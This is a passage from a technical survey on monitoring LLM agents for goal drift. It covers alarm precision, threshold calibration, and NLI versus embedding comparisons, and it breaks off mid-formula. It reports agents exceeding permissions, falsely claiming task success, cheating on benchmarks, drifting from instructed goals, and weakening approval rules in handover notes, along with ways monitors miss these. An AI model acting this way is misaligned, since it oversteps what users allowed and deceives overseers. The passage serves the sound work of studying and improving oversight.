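### Most alarms are false when shifts are rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if nearly everything it checks is harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, and 10 of them contain a goal shift. A monitor that detects 80% of shifts and has a 5% false positive rate would raise 8 true alarms (80% of 10) and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990).

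The share of alarms that are true is called precision. If π is the share of cases that are real shifts, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In this example, precision is 8/507.5, or about 1.6%. If each alarm took two minutes to check, a reviewer would spend about 17 hours finding eight shifts. In the table, the detection rate stays at 80% while the false positive rate falls.

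| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.08% | 8 | 50% |

An operator can still use the score to decide which steps to read first, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend. The monitor's 508 alarms include eight shifts, while a reviewer who checked 508 steps at random would find half a shift on average. But a monitor that automatically stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt harmless work about 60 times for each shift it caught.

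Published tests rarely reveal this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

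The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those the benchmark classes as difficult. Its precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary and 3.9% if all had been difficult. For agents that do varied or unusual work, precision is likely to be nearer the lower figure.

In the email test, one encoder that Sekar and colleagues tested had a precision of 99.65% when half the pairs contained attacks. It detected 81.78% of attacks and had a reported false positive rate of 1.7%. At those rates, its precision would fall to 4.6% if only one pair in 1,000 contained an attack. The paper's accuracy figure implies a lower false positive rate of about 0.3%, but even then precision would be only about 22%.

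### Setting a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate

The simplest way to control the false alarm rate is to score a collection of harmless cases and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them lies above it. With 1,000 harmless texts and a target of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 50th-largest distance. This method needs no examples of goal shifts. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, it also fixes the false positive rate regardless of how common misuse is, although precision still depends on that.

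Some false-alarm rates may be impossible to achieve. If 3% of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%. This is a bigger problem for monitors that give whole-number ratings than for cosine distances, which are rarely equal.

A small sample can also make a threshold look safer than it is. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accounts for this uncertainty. The monitored agent, which operates a desktop computer, failed 71 of 361 test tasks but reported success on 64 of those failures, so its own reports were unreliable.

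CURA doesn't measure the distance from an instruction. At each step it combines six signals, including the amount of text the agent produces, phrases such as "going in circles", and how unusual the next screen looks compared with successful runs. It converts them into a step score S(t) and accumulates the evidence:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + S(t) − 0.5)

If W starts at 0 and the next four step scores are 0.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, W becomes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The effect of a brief oddity soon fades, but a run of suspicious steps raises W until it reaches the threshold and triggers the alarm.

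Kumar and colleagues set the threshold by applying Learn-then-Test to successful runs held out of training. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, at which false alarms are rare, and lowers it in stages. At each stage, a statistical test checks whether the underlying false alarm rate could exceed the operator's limit. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails the test and keeps the last one that passed. With 95% confidence, the false alarm rate on similar runs is within the limit.

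The extra confidence makes the threshold stricter. With 100 successful runs and a 10% limit, a threshold passes only if it causes at most four false alarms, because a threshold with a true rate of 10% would still cause five or fewer about 6% of the time. Even with no false alarms, an operator needs 29 harmless cases to certify a rate of at most 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In the 10,000-step example, even a rate of 0.1% would produce more false alarms than true ones.

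CURA's results show how much detection an operator gives up for fewer false alarms.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

These rates are per run, so they are not directly comparable with per-step rates. If steps were independent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless 20-step runs.

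The guarantee covers only false alarms. At the 10% limit, CURA detected 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% in the browser, and none of the five in the document editor and media player. It tended to miss failed runs that ended quickly and without obvious trouble. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled. An operator therefore has to recalibrate after changing the model, and probably after giving the agent a new kind of work.

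### Why calibration can't fix overlapping scores

Calibration sets the threshold but doesn't change the scores. If goal shifts and harmless changes produce the same distribution of distances, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless changes will detect only 5% of goal shifts. If goal shifts tend to produce smaller distances, it will detect even fewer.

We can estimate the effect by assuming that the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the detection rate at any false positive rate.

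| AUROC | Example | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | Altered instructions, second set (Frias) | 0.6% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.551 | Failed customer-service runs (Naagarajan and Streif) | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.694 | Airline runs only (Naagarajan and Streif) | 18% | 0.9% |
| 0.83 | Prompts from real sessions (*Nautilus Compass*) | 38% | 4% |
| 0.95 | Hypothetical | 75% | 22% |

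Real distances won't follow these curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, detecting 80% of shifts at a 5% false positive rate, as in the 10,000-step example, would require an AUROC of about 0.96. With an AUROC of 0.83, the monitor would catch about four of the ten shifts and still raise 500 false alarms.

To catch more goal shifts without more false alarms, an operator needs a score that better separates shifts from normal behavior. Adding embeddings doesn't guarantee a better score. When Kumar and colleagues added text embeddings of the agent's reasoning to simpler measurements, the AUROC for detecting failures fell from 0.748 to 0.738, because 71 failures were too few for the model to learn which of the 384 extra numbers mattered.

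## What if the agent's behaviour shifts but its stated goal does not?

Better encoders and thresholds don't help when the shift doesn't appear in the text that the monitor compares. An agent can describe its goal correctly while it holds the wrong shares, reads someone else's mail or breaks a rule that a summary left out. Researchers have measured such failures mostly by checking what agents did, so we have to infer from how embedding monitors work what one would have detected in each experiment.

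### Drift by action and by inaction

Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives prices and news and then buys or sells. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of its context, sets a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some of the available shares serve that goal, and the others serve the competing goal of maximising profit.

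In one experiment, emails and news articles pressed the agent towards the competing goal without ever ordering it to switch. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the firm reached a financial target, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways:

- **Drift by action** is the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right shares in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2.
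- **Drift by inaction** is the share of the final portfolio that the agent should have sold but still holds, minus the same share in the undisturbed run.

Negative differences count as zero, so both scores, unlike cosine distance, register only movement away from the goal.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly in every case. It reduced drift less when agents had to switch goals, and in that setting inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, kept buying the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the old ones.

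Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-performing model, showed the clearest gap between words and behaviour. In 240 goal-switching runs, it never drifted through action, and it never gave a wrong goal when researchers asked for one at the end of each run. Yet in the hardest condition, with 64 steps of profit-seeking followed by pressure to continue, its inaction score was 0.72, meaning it still held most of the shares it should have sold.

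| Text that a monitor might embed | Would the unsold shares show up? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | No. It never changes, so the distance is zero. |
| Stated goal | No. The agent still states the right goal. |
| Messages about new purchases | Probably not. The new purchases serve the right goal. |
| List of current holdings | Yes, but as amounts beside company names, and encoders are poor at comparing amounts. |

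The other three models' stated goals mostly drifted along with their behaviour. GPT-4o mini stated a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs. Asking an agent for its goal can therefore help detect a shift, although a mixed goal, such as balancing profit and emissions, may still have an embedding close to that of the original goal.

When Arike and colleagues cleared the agent's history before the switch but left its portfolio intact, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit-seeking phase. This suggests that the drift came largely from agents repeating what they had done before. A monitor that compares each message with the previous one would probably count this repetition as stability.

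### Drift picked up from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They scored the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total

Here "right" is the amount invested in shares that serve the goal, and "wrong" is the amount invested in shares that oppose it. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the fraction of the budget in the wrong group. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

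Under pressure alone, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models' drift stayed at zero for 30 steps apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal. When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

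Some of this drift does appear in the agents' messages. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B wrote of a "commitment to sustainability", although its system prompt told it to maximise profit. A monitor that compared this message with the system prompt might detect the change, if its encoder could distinguish well enough between the two approaches to investing.

Recalibrating the monitor after a model change is normally sensible, but it could also hide the drift. If the agent had already inherited the drift, the new baseline would include it, and later messages would resemble the baseline because both reflected the same drift.

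Qwen3-235B also failed through inaction, this time without an inherited history. After a temporary phase of cutting emissions, it correctly wrote that "profit maximization is the sole objective". It called two of its low-growth holdings "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. The system prompt had told it to put its entire budget, including earlier investments, into the fastest-growing shares. A monitor would receive a message with the right goal and the right analysis, and the only sign of failure would be that the agent hadn't sold the holdings.

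Unclear instructions explain some of the inaction. An earlier version of the prompt didn't say that the budget included existing investments. Adding this made GPT-5-mini follow the goal consistently but made little difference to most other models.

Menon and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the goal changes but the agent's behaviour does not. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they edited the system prompt to change its goal to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. A monitor of the agent's messages would register little change, even though the agent should have changed its behaviour. Monitoring the system prompt could reveal the edit, but the edit was authorised.

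Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room queue, and most of the newer models recovered fully. The trading results show that agents can inherit drift, but how often they do depends on the task. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Overreach on the way to a good answer

An agent can also exceed its permissions while doing the job it was asked to do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* counts a run as drift when the agent takes at least one action that crosses the task's limits on data, tools, scope or time, and does so in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker's instruction.

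In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record in the agent's context contains everything it needs. A compliant agent uses only that record, while a drifting one also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 such tasks in seven domains. Each task has a permitted way to complete it and several tempting shortcuts. The researchers tested 13 models, four of them also in two additional agent frameworks, for a total of 25,207 runs. The table gives results for six models in the plain set-up.

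| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.925 | 0.605 | 0.370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.919 | 0.434 | 0.527 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.825 | 0.236 | 0.627 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.627 | 0.168 | 0.533 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.251 |

The most capable models had drift rates of 0.43 to 0.61. Ministral-3-14B completed fewer tasks than they did overall, but it completed the most tasks without drifting. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift rate is less impressive because it did little and so had few chances to overstep.

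Drift was usually avoidable. Across eight models with up to four runs each, at least one run completed the task without drifting in 86.18% of the 644 tasks analysed. No run completed 54 of the other 89 tasks, and only runs that drifted completed the remaining 35.

The benchmark is a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Its automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. If a task failed this check, a model revised it, often by making the shortcut more tempting, and people reviewed the tasks that still failed after three rounds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used for the trial runs, later had the highest drift rate. Part of its score may reflect how the researchers selected the tasks.

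The benchmark detects drift by matching tool calls against a list of annotated violations. A call counts if it uses the listed tool and includes the listed arguments. If the list contains a search of the manager's mailbox, any keyword search of that mailbox counts. Reading the same emails through an unlisted tool doesn't, so the benchmark can miss new forms of overreach. It may also overcount, because some annotations in a human check of 20 tasks lacked a required argument and could match too many calls. Only 12 of the 20 tasks passed all five quality checks.

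In the email example, an embedding monitor would get little signal of the drift, because the instruction stays the same and the finished draft is still a follow-up email to the same person. If the monitor embeds the tool calls as text, the mailbox search is included, but its distance from the instruction doesn't depend on whether the user allowed it. This kind of drift is also difficult to catch with an LLM judge that reviews single actions, because each call can look reasonable by itself.

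Sometimes the agent reports its overreach. One user asked for a scheduling poll, a link to share, and the winning time once four people had voted. Three tool calls were enough for this, but in one run Claude Sonnet 4.6 took three more actions, including sending calendar invitations after the polling service returned a field recommending them. It then listed the invitations among its completed work. A person reading that message could notice the problem, but the message's embedding would probably remain close to that of the request, since calendar invitations are a normal part of scheduling a meeting.

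Comparing an agent with its own past runs might not help either. For the three models with the highest drift rates, tasks that produced drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A baseline built from earlier successful runs would probably include the same overreach.

Changing the agent's framework reduced drift in some cases. When a separate planning step came before execution, the drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but the completion rate among runs that didn't drift also fell, from 0.94 to 0.23.

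### Rules that disappear in summaries

A safety rule can stop governing the action it was meant to govern even if nobody revokes it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. It can happen when an agent summarises the rule, delegates the work or passes information through an unchecked channel. In their illustration, a ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". The illustration isn't a measured case, but other researchers have measured similar losses.

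*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolated the effect of missing constraints by comparing agents that had the full history, a summary that kept the constraints, or a summary that omitted them. Agents violated the constraints in 0% of cases with the full history or the faithful summary, and in 87% when the summary omitted them. Shortening the history was therefore harmless in these tests as long as the summary kept the constraints. The tests used four domains chosen because they produced many failures, so 87% is not a typical failure rate.

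*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) explains that rules disappear because a summariser condenses them at the same rate as the surrounding text, unless it distinguishes safety rules from other sentences. Salle and colleagues found less even losses, which were greatest for prohibitions and instructions about how to work.

A lost rule doesn't always cause immediate harm. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, the summary kept the rule against unapproved deletion in only 25 of 100 sessions. In 47 of the other 75, the agent deleted nothing, so its actions didn't show that the rule was missing.

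A drift monitor could compare the summary with the original history, but every summary of a long conversation changes its wording and length. A missing rule would add little to the embedding distance between them, because one sentence barely affects the embedding of a long text. If the monitor instead compared the agent's next message with the original request, both texts would be about clearing an inbox.

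Keeping the rules in a separate list preserves more of them than summarising does. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read only the user's messages and add any constraints to a list. Across three kinds of task, the list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints, while the summaries retained 1% to 12% on average. An operator could also use such a list as a monitor's reference text, so that thousands of other words wouldn't obscure the absence of a rule.

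Agents can break a rule even when it is still in their context. When Wang and colleagues restated the deletion rule immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Salle and colleagues found that agents began cheating on their coding benchmark before the first compaction, while all the anti-cheating rules were still in context. In both cases, comparing the rule's text with the original would not reveal the violations.

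### Rules that lose their force in handovers

When one agent hands work to another, a rule can remain visible but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated office tasks. One model correctly identified a missing approval, another wrote a handover note, and a third chose an action from that note without access to the full policy. In one example, the policy required a security review before a document could be shared. The note still mentioned the missing approval, but called it a formality that shouldn't delay the work, and the next agent tried to send the document.

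| How the rule reached the next agent | Rule lost its force | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised with its required fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Summarised through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The effect on notes is stronger evidence than the exact rates of forbidden action. Sun and colleagues' basic set-up treated an explicit stop as binding but let the next agent proceed past a caveat, so weakening a note made a forbidden action more likely by design. Real agents might be either more or less cautious than this.

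The refund agent's note might change from "Manager approval is missing, so do not send the refund" to "Manager approval is missing, but send the refund". The two notes have a lexical overlap of 0.64. An embedding monitor could compare them, but as with other small reversals, it could miss the change in meaning because most of the wording stays the same. A note that calls the approval a formality may be even harder to detect, because it weakens the rule without directly contradicting it.

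The monitor also needs access to the note. In 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, Li and colleagues found private information in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in the messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output cut the rate there to 2.9% but left the rate in messages unchanged. These were privacy leaks rather than goal shifts, but a drift monitor that embeds only final outputs would likewise miss anything that appears only in messages between agents.

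Sun and colleagues also replayed 64 handover notes, most of them damaged, while changing only the instructions to the agent that received them. With the basic instructions, the agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the instructions told it to check first for visible authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6%. The notes were identical, so a monitor that embedded them would have given both conditions the same score.

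## Do natural language inference models catch what cosine distance misses?

A monitor with access to an altered instruction or a weakened handover note can use a natural language inference (NLI) model instead of measuring a distance. The model takes the old and new texts together and predicts whether one follows from the other, which can show whether a rule has become wider or narrower. In principle this suits goal shifts much better than cosine distance, but the results are mixed, and the NLI model that Frias tried did little better than chance on separately written instructions.

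### What an NLI model compares

An NLI model takes two texts in a fixed order, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels. For example, the premise could be "The agent must not export customer records".

- **Entailment:** the hypothesis follows from the premise, as "The agent must not export customer records to a spreadsheet" does.
- **Contradiction:** the two cannot both hold, as with "The agent must export customer records".
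- **Neutral:** the premise doesn't settle the matter, as with "The agent may issue refunds".

Natural language inference uses a looser definition of entailment than logic does. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) describes an early definition under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This standard is weak when the text being checked sets a spending limit.

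Unlike an encoder, an NLI model can compare "must not export" directly with "must export". *MOLDCAST* (2026), a paper on searching for contradictions, explains why cosine similarity can't serve as a contradiction score. If contradictory texts had to score high, a prohibition and its paraphrase would both have to be close to the order that contradicts them. They would then be close to each other, so the paraphrase would also score as a contradiction.

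Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, split the judgement into two parts: whether the texts describe the same event, and whether they agree in affirming or denying it. In their formula

r = m × ρ

m is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, while ρ is +1 if the two texts agree and −1 if they disagree. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. "Export customer records" and "Do not export customer records" give −1, while an instruction about parcels gives 0. A cosine distance mixes the two parts in one number.

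Doan and colleagues asked general language models to choose between "true", "false" and "unknown". Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on simple negations with "did not". But when the events didn't match, four of the seven models were right less than 60% of the time, because they answered "true" or "false" when the correct answer was "unknown". A monitor with this fault could report a harmless subtask as a contradiction.

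### A test in both directions

"May read and edit reports" entails "may read reports", but not the reverse. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) uses this asymmetry to sort changes into five classes. In the table, E(a, b) is the probability that text a entails text b, and C(a, b) is the probability that a contradicts b.

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
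|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | C(new, old) ≥ 0.65 | The new text conflicts with the old one |
| Equivalent | E(new, old) ≥ 0.30 and E(old, new) ≥ 0.30 | Both say much the same |
| Expanded | E(new, old) ≥ 0.30 and E(old, new) < 0.30 | The new text keeps the old content and adds to it |
| Contracted | E(new, old) < 0.30 and E(old, new) ≥ 0.30 | The new text keeps only part of the old content |
| Drifted or lost | Both below 0.30 | The old content is gone, but nothing contradicts it |

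The test checks for contradiction first and considers the other classes only if it finds none. Contradiction is symmetric in logic, but NLI scores can change when the two texts are swapped. Cao and Dou found that accepting a contradiction in either direction produced more false contradictions, so they check only whether the new text contradicts the old one.

They chose the two thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 145 agent outputs, whose labels came from an LLM and were corrected by a person. Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose the NLI model gives a 60% probability that a new text contradicts the old one, and a 35% probability of entailment in each direction. The test labels the pair "equivalent" despite the 60% probability of contradiction. To protect a prohibition, an operator would want a much lower contradiction threshold and would have to accept more false alarms.

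### One claim, five agents

Cao and Dou used the test to follow factual claims along a chain of five agents, each running a different model, always in the same order. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. Each agent received only the previous agent's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" of it, with nothing to verify it against. Every row compares an agent's output with the original claim.

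| | 1st agent (Qwen) | 3rd (Llama) | 4th (Mistral) | 5th (Granite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 93.53% | 79.27% | 41.60% | 31.33% |
| Expanded | 3.47% | 3.53% | 22.80% | 28.93% |
| Contracted | 0.73% | 5.33% | 7.80% | 6.73% |
| Contradicted | 1.93% | 8.87% | 19.73% | 20.67% |
| Drifted or lost | 0.33% | 3.00% | 8.07% | 12.33% |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

The mean distance grew tenfold, so an operator who tracked the average over thousands of messages would notice a change. An alarm on individual messages would miss many of the changed outputs if its limit were 0.4, as in the monitor that Frias audited. Cosine distance is never negative, so with a mean of 0.194, at most 48.5% of the outputs could reach 0.4 (0.194 / 0.4). But 68.67% of the outputs were no longer equivalent, so at least 20% of all outputs had changed class and still lay below 0.4. The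 real share is probably much higher, because this minimum requires every distance to be either 0 or exactly 0.4. Cao and Dou used a different encoder from the one in that monitor, so the comparison is only approximate.

An NLI model assigned the five classes. It labelled 20.67% of outputs as contradictions, but human readers might have counted more or fewer. The experiment therefore can't show that NLI is more accurate than cosine distance. Cao and Dou could have used the 145 corrected labels to estimate the model's accuracy, but they report only the thresholds they chose.

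It is also unclear why the claims changed so much. The sharpest fall came at Mistral, but because the models ran in a fixed order, Mistral's effect cannot be separated from that of its place in the chain. When a single model filled all five places, the equivalent share fell only from 74.73% to 62.67%, averaged over the five models.

In another condition, a structured record prevented much of the change. It gave each agent the claim, its source, its evidence and a note on whether anything supported it. After five agents, 95.73% of the outputs were still equivalent and 2.07% were contradicted. If rules behave like claims, passing them on in a fixed record may work better than detecting changes afterwards.

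### Expanded permissions and contracted prohibitions

The five classes need a further step to show whether a change gives the agent more permission. Changing "The agent may read reports" to "The agent may read and edit reports" expands the rule. Changing "Do not delete any file" to "Do not delete system files" contracts the rule, because the old ban also covered all other files. Both changes let the agent do more.

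The labels differ because negation reverses the direction of entailment. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example that "Mary didn't write a paper" entails "Mary didn't write a linguistics paper". Without the negation, "Mary wrote a linguistics paper" entails "Mary wrote a paper". A monitor therefore has to account for the kind of rule it is comparing.

| Kind of rule | If it expands | If it contracts |
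|---|---|---|
| Permission ("may") | **The agent may do more** | The agent may do less |
| Prohibition ("must not") | The agent may do less | **The agent may do more** |
| Duty ("must") | The agent must do more | **The agent must do less** |

The three changes in bold are the ones that should raise an alarm, along with contradictions of any rule.

Changing the refund agent's limit from $50 to $500 expands the permission "The agent may issue refunds up to $50" and contracts the requirement "The agent must ask a manager before any refund over $50". If the monitor compared the whole instructions at once, neither version would entail the other, and the result would be "drifted or lost" or perhaps "contradicted". Cutting the limit to $5 would give the same result. To tell whether the limit rose or fell, the monitor has to split the instructions into single rules, match each new rule to an old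 one and decide what kind of rule each is, and it can get any of these steps wrong.

Searching for the word "not" won't find every rule that reverses the direction of entailment. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that such reversals are surprisingly widespread and also occur in the "if" part of conditional sentences. For example, "If a refund exceeds $50, ask a manager" contains no negation, but raising the limit to $500 makes the rule apply to fewer refunds.

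In theory, the two-direction test should also catch weakened duties, which cosine distance ranked backwards in Frias's audit. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "must" entails "may" but not the reverse. A duty has therefore contracted when it becomes an option and, by the same reasoning, when it becomes a recommendation.

Language models don't always follow this logic. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 problems about obligations and permissions. GPT-4o solved 84% without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. Most of the models did worse on the step from obligation to permission. For instance, given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion "You can choose to take care of your health" because it took "can choose to" to mean that the duty was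 optional. That is a reasonable reading, so the verdict can depend on how the conclusion is phrased.

The word "or" causes a more dangerous problem. The models usually treated "You may travel to Japan or France" as entailing "You may travel to Japan". They also tended to treat "You may learn to sing" as entailing "You may learn to sing or dance". A model that makes both kinds of inference would find that "The agent may issue refunds" and "The agent may issue refunds or store credit" entail each other. The test would then label them equivalent and miss the wider permission. These were general language models from 2024, so a team would need to check whether its own NLI model makes the same mistake.

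### Tests on instructions and policies

Frias tried replacing the audited monitor's cosine score with an NLI model. The model's AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of altered instructions and 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session. Cosine distance had scored 0.285 and 0.267, so it tended to rank the cases backwards, which the NLI model did not.

The 95% confidence interval for the second score runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been slightly useful or worse than guessing. Its performance on the first set, which has only five faithful rewrites, probably didn't carry over to the second. Frias calls the NLI model "not a repair on this evidence", which seems fair. The audit doesn't report NLI results separately for each type of edit, such as weakened duties or changed amounts, so the model might still be good at catching some of them.

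In a larger test, *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserted 100 conflicts into a local government's personnel policies and 50 into a university's, including cases where one clause permits what another forbids. It also used 52 confidentiality agreements in which people had already marked the contradictions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Documents | NLI model | Best large language model |
|---|---|---|
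| Local government policies | 0.611 | 0.840 |
| University policies | 0.469 | 0.869 |
| Confidentiality agreements | 0.330 | 0.921 |

The NLI model found 62 of the 100 conflicts in the local government policies and raised 41 false alarms. It caught only 39% of the conflicts between a specific provision and a general rule, and almost none over deadlines or over who had final authority. An edit that moved refund approval from the manager to a shift leader could therefore go unnoticed.

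Missing context caused part of the difficulty, since a policy often states a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. When GPT-5.1 received the clauses around each pair, its false alarms on the local government policies fell from 29 to 5. The NLI model received only the pair. But GPT-5.1 still scored 0.771 without the extra clauses, so context doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models.

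The task was also harder than a drift monitor's in one respect. Many of the conflicting rules came from different documents, and Sami and colleagues had reworded them to fit their new surroundings. A monitor that compares two versions of the same rule should need less context and handle fewer differences in vocabulary.

A larger NLI model may or may not help. On the confidentiality agreements, it raised F1 only from 0.330 to 0.335. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) reports a larger gain on 100 hand-labelled pairs of medical answers, where accuracy rose from 79% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest.

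*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for agents to merge their memories using both embeddings and NLI. Embedding similarity helps to recognise related claims, and an NLI verdict flags conflicts. The system keeps both conflicting claims for someone to settle later. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.968, but that score measures decisions about which claims to merge, so it doesn't show that the NLI part reliably finds contradictions. A drift monitor could similarly use embeddings to match each new rule to an old one and NLI to compare them.

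### Negation and shared words

NLI models learn from large collections of labelled sentence pairs, which contain few useful examples of negation. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that a reader could often ignore the few negations in the standard collections and still choose the right label. They made new pairs by adding negations to existing ones. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained RoBERTa-large on each collection and tested it on these new pairs.

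| Collection | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on newly negated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 93.1% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| RTE | 83.4% | 84.7% |

The model did much worse on two of the three. Rezaei and Blanco then trained it further on sentences in which they had added or removed a negation. This raised its accuracy on negated SNLI pairs to at most 56.5% and didn't improve its accuracy on negated MNLI pairs. Smaller models gained more. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and Qwen3-8B's near-perfect results suggest that newer language models handle simple negation much better. However, many NLI models in use are still similar to RoBERTa in size and type.

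NLI models can also repeat the main fault of cosine distance. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes how models trained on MNLI wrongly associate shared words with entailment. Such a model may label "The judge and the president advised the scientist" as entailing "The scientist advised the judge". The same error could lead it to label "The agent must report to the manager" and "The manager must report to the agent" as entailing each other, and the two-direction test would then classify them as equivalent.

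Training data can encourage models to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a rule that used only word overlap, predicting entailment when it was high, had an F1 score of 56.95% on unfiltered data. It scored 39.66% on a harder set, after the researchers had removed many such clues.

Even without misleading overlap, a model's verdict can depend on what a sentence is about. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaced a word that both texts shared with another plausible word, without changing the correct label. Models classified the individual variants about as well as the originals. But accuracy fell when a problem counted as solved only if the model got most of its variants right. Most models kept their original score only when about half the variants had to be correct. So a team that tests its monitor on rules about refunds can't assume the monitor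 will classify the same rules about invoices correctly.

### Scope, hints and long texts

To detect a change of scope, the model must identify which terms include others. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) found that models sometimes had difficulty when the premise mentioned a "man" and the hypothesis a "person". The change from "any file" to "system files" involves the same kind of relation.

A text can also weaken a rule by implication. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) trained a large model on each of four standard NLI datasets. The resulting models were very accurate on conclusions that a text stated, but most were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on conclusions that it implied. This weakness matters for the damaged handover notes that Sun and colleagues studied, because a note that calls an approval a formality may imply that the next agent can skip it.

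Long texts cause two further problems. The NLI model in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) could read at most 512 tokens, so adding the context often meant truncating it. Without the context, the model gave the wrong label when a sentence contained a word like "it" that referred to something earlier.

A monitor can get around the length limit by splitting the long text into chunks and checking one rule at a time. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores a claim c against all the chunks k of a document as

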